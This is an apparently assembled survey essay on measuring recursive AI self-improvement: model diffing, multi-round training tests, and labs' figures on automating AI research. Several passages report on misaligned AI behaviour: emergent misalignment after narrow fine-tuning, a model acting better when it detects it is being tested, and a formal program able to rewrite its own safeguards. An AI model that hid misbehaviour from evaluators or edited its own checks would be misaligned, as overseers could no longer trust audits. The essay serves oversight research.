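Giving agents memory, stored skills and feedback raised the HumanEval score from 41.4% to 62.8%, but didn't make the agents reconsider their plans. Human advice changed the initial plan, but the agents then went back to small adjustments. Giving agents two to eight times as much computation for their own reasoning helped on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest.

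Rarely switching strategies isn't necessarily a mistake, because a new strategy can use up hours of a limited budget. A better test would make some agents switch at random points and compare their results with those of agents that carried on. But Wang's robot agents also rarely switched, and kept asking for repairs to a vision model that couldn't do the job when they needed a different kind of model.

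### From one round to many

PostTrainBench covers one round of improvement. The agent trains a small model, which never trains anything itself, and the agent is no better at training afterwards. The rise in scores from one Claude version to the next came from work at Anthropic that the benchmark doesn't measure.

The score is still a useful proxy for recursive self-improvement, because a system that improves its successors by training them must be able to run a training project. It is also closer to the final product than Anthropic's task of speeding up training code. But the proxy could fail if skill at tuning a small model for one benchmark doesn't carry over to a large model that has to do many things well.

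In a multi-round version, an agent would post-train a copy of its own base model, which would become the next agent. A swap test between the old and new agents, on target benchmarks not used in the new agent's training, would show whether the new agent was better at post-training. The gains would be compounding only if the newer agent's advantage grew over several generations. In the frozen-improver control, the original agent would do the training in every round.

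*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents one part of a recursive system. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks and records agents' attempts at them, so that a model can learn post-training from the records. People still decide how the model learns from these records. In a recursive version, the improved model would run the next round.

Each generation would need its own audit, because more rounds don't reliably improve results. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, 78% of the agent searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower score.

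The comparison would also be fairly expensive. Opus 4.6's overall score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If two agents' scores both varied this much and each agent were run three times, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance. One run through the 28 tasks costs up to $840 for GPUs and $600 to $750 for Opus 4.6, so the six runs would cost roughly $9,000, not counting the cost of training the new agent.

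The small size of the models being trained is a more serious obstacle. In tests by Rank and colleagues, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking were far larger than the models they trained, but those models scored no better than the untrained base model. GLM-4.7 scored about 20% on Wizwand, which suggests that the set-up matters, but a 4-billion-parameter successor would probably fail in either set-up. If both agents in a swap test failed, the test would find no difference between them even if one had learned something useful. A multi-round test needs a base model large enough to work as an agent, and post-training one would take much more than ten hours on a single GPU.

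## Comparing a network's insides before and after an update

Analysts can compare what a model computes before and after an update, even though they can't read the change to its weights as they would an edit to a scaffold. This comparison is called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens it to the version-control tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

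Comparing the weights directly reveals less. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied models after reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outputs. A rank-1 part of the weight update, the simplest kind of change a matrix of weights can undergo, was enough to recover the gain in reasoning. The part that mattered was therefore simple, but an analyst can't tell from its shape alone what the model now does differently.

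### How model diffing works

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each list $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of features:

$$x\approx b+\sum_f z_f\,d_f.$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction that stands for feature $f$, $z_f$ is how strongly the feature fires, and $b$ is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the $z_f$ are zero. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the end of a paragraph. A comparison then takes five steps:

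1. Run the old and new versions of the model on the same text and record their activations.
2. Learn one dictionary of features that serves both versions.
3. Find the features that appeared, vanished, or now fire more or less strongly.
4. Read the passages on which those features fire most, and label each feature.
5. Add a feature's direction to the old model's activations, which is called steering, and see whether the new behaviour appears. Then remove the feature from the new model and see whether the behaviour stops.

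The shared dictionary in step 2 is essential. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained separately number their features differently and even learn partly different ones, so feature 500 in one may have no counterpart in the other. One solution is to train a single dictionary on activations from all the versions. Another is a crosscoder, which gives each feature a separate direction in each model. The lengths of those directions show which model uses the feature:

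$$R_f=\frac{\lVert d_f^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert d_f^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_f^{\text{new}}\rVert}.$$

A feature with length 0.9 in the old model and 0.1 in the new one has an $R_f$ of 0.9, so training has nearly removed it. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 0 means the feature is new.

Step 5 is needed to explain the new behaviour rather than just describe the update, because training changes many features at once and some of them change alongside the behaviour without causing it.

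### Explaining a gain after the fact

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through 13 checkpoints of an RL run on mathematics problems. To earn the reward, the model had to give a correct answer in a set format, such as inside a pair of answer tags. The researchers trained one dictionary of 12,288 features on all the checkpoints and found that only about ten features changed much. The features that strengthened fired on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and breaks between steps. Those that weakened fired on details such as the people, objects and units in a problem.

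Du and colleagues then steered the original model with the strengthened features, without training it:

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Uses the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The score that the reward tracked more than tripled, but the share of correct answers in any format rose by only 3.3 points. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the rise amounts to about four more correct answers. Most of the gain in the tracked score came from formatting answers so the grader could read them. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but in the table the steered model slightly outscored the trained one.

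A grader that ignored the wrapper would also have shown that the gain was mostly formatting, without looking inside the model. The steering experiment added causal evidence, because strengthening those features was enough to produce the effect and steering in random directions did not produce the same peak.

Another 2,000 training steps did improve the reasoning, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the trained model's arithmetic depends on. Removing them cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But in a test where RL had added about 34 points, forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model added only 6. The trained model keeps these features active throughout an answer, while in the original they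 fade, and forcing them on by a fixed amount can't reproduce the trained model's pattern.

An explanation at the level of outputs can also account for much of an improvement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its RL-trained version on 120 competition problems, where training raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model recovered 90.5% of that gain when the trained model chose the token at about 4% of positions, where the two models' top choices differed. This traces most of the improvement to a small share of token choices, but it doesn't explain how the trained model makes them.

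The largest internal change may not be the one that matters. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small models to play noughts and crosses, a game simple enough that all 5,478 positions can be listed. After training, the models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up. Untrained models made to answer in the same format found it in at most 8%.

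The most noticeable change was in the middle layers of the best model. By one statistical measure, its activations there separated early, middle and late positions 8.5 times as clearly as before, but separated the two players' turns only one-seventeenth as clearly. Yet steering the model along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was didn't change its moves. To find where the model chose its move, Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of positions with different best moves and copied activations from the first position in each pair into the model's processing of the second. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the first position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they copied nothing. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

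Nagar and Tan also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts about the game from the activations. Probes for strategic situations and board symmetry did no better on the model after its training than before. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to rely more on what the prompt already states, such as whose turn it is, and gained no new strategic concepts.

That conclusion seems too strong. Knowing whose turn it is and how far the game has gone doesn't tell a player which square to take, so something else must account for much of the improvement. The researchers tested seven hypotheses and read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote out its reasoning. They acknowledge that this would miss any computation that happens during the reasoning.

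### Detecting changes that tests miss

A self-improvement loop can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. The model then began to give malicious answers about unrelated matters, such as suggesting a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

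To find the cause, they used 44 prompts that tend to draw out such behaviour and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more strongly each fired after training. They steered the original model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that best controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that other researchers have since looked for such features in Llama and Qwen models, and extends the search to Gemma.

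This method needs a known behaviour, because the analyst has to check whether steering produces it. Once someone has found the feature, it can serve as an early warning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that monitoring it sometimes let them predict that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their tests of the model's answers showed any. They also produced the same broad misbehaviour through RL with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, so such a warning could be useful in self-graded training, where Zhou's judge came to accept most wrong answers.

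Tests can also miss a change because the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internals over the course of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features representing a scenario as artificial grew more prominent during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. This is the best evidence that model diffing can add to an audit, because a good score means less if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Anthropic says that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

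Searching for differences without a particular behaviour in mind would be more useful still, and Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with models from different developers. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls censorship and agreement with Chinese government narratives, and one in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for claims of American superiority. Steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly. However, these are large differences between separately built models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. A loop that trains a model in many small rounds may produce similarly subtle changes.

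### Predicting the next round

For a process claim, the most valuable internal measure would predict whether the updated model will be a better improver. No known study links any internal measure to later improver gain.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses model diffing to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, or of making a model forget something, without using the fine-tuning data. Its predictions concern an update that has already happened. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the question. It models rounds in which a system trains on its own answers that pass a check. A better model gets more answers accepted, which gives it more training data for the next round. The theory also explains why the gains eventually level off. However, the number of accepted answers is a black-box measure.

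A plausible internal measure can mislead. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, about 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Someone who took this to mean that further training would help little would have stopped well before the model's reasoning improved.

To test a candidate measure, researchers would record it for many improvers, run a swap test on each, and see whether the measure predicted the gains. The main obstacle is that the census contains only a handful of swap tests, far too few to establish a correlation even if researchers had recorded the same measure in all of them.

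### The introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues suggest a more theoretical predictor, which is how well a system can model itself. They build on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a machine below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build machines at least as complex as itself. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold for introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and fix its faults. Below the threshold, errors accumulate and gains stall, while at or above it each round brings a real gain.

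Their formal model is a program that can recover its own source code $e$. It simulates that code for at most $T$ steps with a simulator $f_T$, judges the result with an evaluator $V$, and writes a successor with a modifier $M$:

$$e'=M\big(V(f_T(e))\big).$$

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues then prove that a program of this form can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of edits. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible texts in order, so the program can also turn itself into any worse program. Their result shows that every part of the program can change, but not that the changes will be improvements.

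According to a second theorem, a system able to compute any edit to itself must contain a complete description of itself. The theorem applies only if nothing outside the system supplies its code, and the proof treats every edit as writing out the whole successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents don't fit these assumptions, because they read their code from files and can change one passage at a time. A model whose developers give it a copy of its own weights doesn't fit them either. Such a system still depends on outside help, as Zhang and colleagues reply, but that doesn't mean its gains must stall.

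The evidence about real models is mixed, and it comes from a literature review rather than new experiments. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Another study compared 21 models and found no sign of such privileged access. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", which is partial and unreliable. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that poor introspection makes self-improvement stall. They acknowledge that it could also stall because models trained on model-written text lose variety from one generation to the next.

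Neither the theorems nor the review therefore supports the claim that lasting gains begin at a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture, say that no numerical scale for it exists, and leave open whether the change would be sharp or gradual. Researchers could start by giving two copies of an improver the same budget, and giving only one of them a detailed analysis of its own internals. If that copy consistently produced better successors, the result would at least show that self-knowledge helps.

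### Incomplete features and mismatched models

Dictionaries of features leave out much of the variation in a model's activations. The one that Du and colleagues used failed to account for about 52% of it in the original model and 54% in the trained model, so a change in the missing part would not show up as a change in any feature. The features found also depend on the method. When they trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same activations, the main strengthened features matched only loosely, with an average similarity of about 0.30, where identical features score 1 and unrelated directions score about 0.05. Every kind showed formatting features strengthening and content features weakening, so that broad finding deserves more trust than a claim about any single feature.

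Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Du and colleagues also saw formatting features grow stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their causal tests on these models were inconclusive. The OpenAI experiments show that steering can work on a much larger model, at least for a broad change in behaviour.

Comparison is also harder when versions are further apart. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that when two checkpoints were further apart in training, a shared dictionary reproduced their activations slightly less well and more of its features never fired. Successive generations of a model also often have different architectures, with activations of different sizes and text split into different tokens. Crosscoders can handle this, but they tend to favour features that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary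 for each model. In a simulation with known differences, this recovered more of the real ones but usually produced more false ones too. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. A measure of how much a model has changed would need to correct for the false alarms.

The comparison also takes a lot of compute. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, and *Reviving Your MNEME* used about 200 million tokens. A loop that updates its model every day would have to repeat the comparison each time, although a dictionary trained on early rounds might remain usable for a while. Whether the result is worth the compute depends on what else that compute could achieve.

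Reading the features used to be the slowest part, since no team can study 2.1 million of them by hand. In automated interpretability, a language model reads the passages where a feature fires and proposes a label. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 for this alongside their own reading. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had Claude Opus 4.1 judge how similarly two models behaved under steering, and checked 25 of its ratings by hand.

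Automation reduces the work of measurement, but it relies on a model with its own biases. A model that labels its successor's features may miss the same things as the successor, just as an audit grader can share the development judge's bias. Labels are easier to check than most judgments, though. An analyst can give a second model only the label and some new passages, have it predict which passages activate the feature, and compare the predictions with the recorded activations. A label that passes this test can still misdescribe how the feature affects the model's behaviour, so the steering experiments remain necessary.

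### Self-interpretation as a route to self-improvement

A system that could interpret its own network might improve itself by finding faulty or wasteful computations and repairing them directly. This would be much closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than ordinary training is. The work would suit language models because it divides into millions of small, repetitive inspections. Better interpretability tools could therefore speed up self-improvement, even though they are meant to monitor it.

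So far, direct editing has been a weak way to add capability. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, steering reproduced the formatting gain but little of the reasoning gain. It also relied on a trained model to identify which features to strengthen, so it copied an improvement that training had already produced. A self-editing system would have to find improvements that training had not produced, and none of the experiments described here did that. Zhang and colleagues, who list feature detectors among the possible routes to their threshold, warn that a system with a partial self-model could damage whatever the model omits. Much could be at risk when a dictionary misses half the variation.

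These are limits of present tools and may not last. If a loop began using readings of its own features to choose its edits, those readings could no longer serve as an audit. Zhang and colleagues show that, in their formal model, a program can rewrite any safeguard that is part of its own code, so a permanent safeguard must be stored where the program can't change it. An auditor's dictionary and labels would need the same protection.

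## How much of the research AI does: the laboratories' own figures

No outsider can copy a whole laboratory and run a swap test on it. Most of the public evidence about self-improvement inside AI companies therefore comes from the companies themselves, which publish figures on how much of their research AI does. A high share would show that people have handed much of the work to AI, but not that the work goes faster.

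### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well they oversee the agents involved, and how they allocate computing power. For the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It goes through internal work records, such as Slack messages and other documents, and rates how much of the work AI did. The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most for the result:

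- **AL0:** AI has no part in the work.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates with people and can do large portions of a task under close direction.
- **AL4:** AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic calls this level "leads".
- **AL5:** AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without people.

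Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

The word "leads" is easy to misread, because someone who leads a research project usually chooses its direction, but at AL4 the direction can come from a person's prompt. The index is a fairly informative measure of loop closure because it covers work other than coding.

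The rise to 26% also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a modest gain in autonomy could have moved a quarter of the work across it. Monthly shares for every level would show whether this happened.

Any such index also depends on how it divides and weights the work. Suppose a team completes nine bug fixes of two hours each, all led by AI, and one experiment of 160 hours, led by a person. AI led 90% of the tasks, but they took only about 10% of the hours. Neither figure reflects which work mattered most to the next model.

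Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Claude may overrate Claude's contribution, and a new version of the rating model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a sample of the records each time and having each new rating model regrade the old records.

### Merged code and judged sessions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't always tell which lines Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines are automatically generated code that no person wrote. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they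 include scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. This did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have spent that long on the fixes.

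Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeed without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months and reached 76% in May.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for the later Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If research consisted of equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 42% of the time. Because the 64% comes only from moments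 when the person chose badly, it is weaker evidence than the rise between models.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

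This is the cleanest of Anthropic's measures, since every model gets the same task and the result is timed. The multiple is harder to interpret because speed-ups compound, so three independent changes that each double the speed give 8x. Counted in doublings, Opus 4 achieved about 1.6, the researcher 2, and Mythos Preview 5.7. Mythos Preview therefore achieved three to four times as many doublings as Opus 4, a large improvement but less startling than the jump from 3x to 52x.

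Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a speed-up of real training. Laboratories have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code for their largest training runs. The comparison with people also stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show how far a researcher could get in a month.

In a broader test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. But the agents used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the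 problem and written the scoring rubric.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a threshold instead of an index. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

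The definition of the intern doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't refute the claim, since an intern may reasonably need help. But a tool that finishes a task alone and one that needs supervision could both meet the definition, and the first frees far more of a researcher's time.

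OpenAI's success rates are not comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person intervened, while Anthropic counts a session as successful only if it needed no corrections. OpenAI also excludes tasks whose outcome its automated classifier couldn't determine, and those tasks may have succeeded less often than the rest.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The figure measures running time, not results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. OpenAI also found that researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

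### Why a share is not a speed-up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 hours become 8, and the other 20 stay as they are. The project now takes 28 hours, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share $s$ of the original work $k$ times faster, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20 hours would limit the speed-up to 5x. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Anthropic reports an example in which human code review became a new bottleneck as engineers merged more code. If people in the hypothetical project had to spend ten more hours checking AI's work, the project would take 38 hours and the speed-up would fall to 2.6x.

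The formula needs the share of pre-AI work that AI now does, but the index's 26% is a share of the work people and AI do now. Using 26% in the formula would therefore give an unsupported limit, that research could run at most 1.35 times faster if AI did its share instantly.

The difference matters because AI changes what people choose to do. A laboratory could have AI lead enough minor extra projects to make up 26% of its work, while its original projects continued at the same pace. The speed-up could also be much larger than the formula suggests. If AI tripled the pace of every task while working under close human direction, research would go three times as fast even though AI led none of it.

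### From code volume to researcher uplift

An eightfold increase in code gives some information about uplift, though it doesn't mean that research increased eightfold. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tried to estimate how much uplift the increase implies. He gives the result as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

His calculation starts from four assumptions. Coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. AI speeds up only coding. A new line of code is equivalent to an old one. And researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. The simplest model, called Cobb-Douglas, then gives research output as

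$$Y=q_n^{\beta}\,q_o^{1-\beta},$$

where $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding used to take. If code rises by a factor $M$ and nothing else changes, uplift is $M^{\beta}$. With $M=8$ and $\beta=0.5$, that is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

This model fixes how easily code can replace other research work. Kwa therefore also tried a more general one, in which a number $\sigma$ describes how easily one can substitute for the other. At a low $\sigma$, extra code is of little use without more ideas and analysis to go with it. At a high $\sigma$, a researcher can make up for less of one by producing more of the other. If AI makes an hour of coding $g$ times as productive, then

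$$U=\big[\beta g^{\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\big]^{1/(\sigma-1)},\qquad M=\frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}},$$

where $U$ is researcher uplift. Setting $M$ to 8 gives these results:

| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
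| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up per hour could produce eight times as much code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Kwa shows that the offset is almost exact when $M$ is near $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the result's stability at 8 is partly a coincidence.

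The result is much less stable when $\beta$ changes. Kwa keeps it at 0.5 for simplicity and says a fuller analysis should vary it. In the simplest model, uplift falls to exactly 2x if coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, falls to 1.9x if it took 30%, and rises to 4.3x if it took 70%. A laboratory that knew how its researchers spent their time before AI could narrow this range considerably.

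The assumption that new lines are equivalent to old ones is also doubtful. In an early-2025 trial by METR, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa uses a middle value of 1.83 but calls the estimate sketchy. Dividing by it would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4x. If AI also speeds up the writing of low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, uplift is between 1.8x and 2.1x.

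Some code is worth little even if it isn't verbose. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong said that AI similarly lets people in product development test more ideas in code, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, which is a reasonable guess, but a value somewhat below 2x seems more plausible than he allows, because modest verbosity and a slightly lower $\beta$ would produce it.

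### Faster researchers and faster research

Anthropic's own estimate looks much lower. In April 2026, its system card for Mythos Preview said that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's AI progress. Kwa points out that this is a different quantity, since progress also depends on computing power. He uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{R\&D speed-up}\approx(\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55}\times(\text{growth in compute})^{0.45}.$$

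Holding compute constant isolates AI's effect on labour. An uplift of 2.83x then speeds up research by 1.77x, and doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5x. Kwa and Anthropic could therefore both be right.

Anthropic has since raised its estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. By Greenblatt's formula, 1.5x corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.1x, close to Kwa's figures after the correction for verbosity.

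### Asking researchers about their own uplift

Laboratories can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would be without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

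The best-known evidence comes from METR's early-2025 trial. For each task, METR randomly decided whether 16 open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. It also isn't clear how to apply the error to a larger estimate. Subtracting 40 percentage points from 4x leaves 3.6x, while reducing 4x by the same proportion as the developers' estimate leaves about 2.7x.

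METR can no longer easily repeat the experiment. Kwa reports that a new randomised trial was not possible because developers now so strongly prefer working with AI. That preference suggests AI has become more useful to them, but without a new trial researchers must rely more on surveys, at a time when the true uplift has probably changed.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours of a 40-hour week on the same work as before, and one hour having AI build dashboards that would have taken 41 hours by hand. That week's output would have taken 80 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report working twice as fast, even if the dashboards were nearly worthless. Anthropic's poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have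 worked on anyway, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still count the extra tasks.

In METR's survey, the median reported speed-up was 3x, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. The true gains may be smaller. METR examined the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may be better calibrated because they know about the earlier trial, or they may be overcorrecting for it.

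The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and academics and doctoral students made up 37% of the sample. METR recommends that laboratories ask about value and that they survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than individual contributors.

### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used survey answers in arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating R&D in any field was very low. In May, METR published a review of that part of the report and found the evidence inadequate.

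METR objected mainly to a survey of how staff used the model. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, a small error that can matter in a small survey. The surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so each answer was over 5% of the total. Even if none of 19 randomly chosen employees thought that a model could do their job, as many as 15% of all employees might still think so.

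The report's argument also focused too narrowly on full automation. AI could substantially accelerate AI research well before then, and METR thought that this could contribute to the same risk. Asking survey respondents only whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect this acceleration.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published a second version of its review to account for the changes. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still criticises the survey's calibration and the lack of discussion of partial automation, and it doesn't cover Mythos Preview.

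Anthropic has since become more cautious about such evidence. In the June post, the company discounts its own survey, and its September index adds a measure that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. In November, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with the company's analysis.

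### What outsiders would need to know

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, reach a similar conclusion about the whole industry. They point out that nobody, from frontier laboratories to the leading hardware vendors, systematically reports the share of research that AI automates, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. They propose policies meant to work under a range of possible rates of progress.

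*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, suggests measures that laboratories could track, such as how researchers spend their time, the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. It combines several measures with different weaknesses because no single one is reliable. For example, a rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or just that the laboratory has bought more chips. Records of researchers' time could help to distinguish the two.

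Those records would also supply two values that Kwa's calculation lacks. How researchers divided their time before AI would give $\beta$, and how they divide it now would indicate $\sigma$. If Anthropic's researchers still spent about half their time coding, $\sigma$ would be close to 1. If coding had fallen to 17% of their time, $\sigma$ would be about 0.5.

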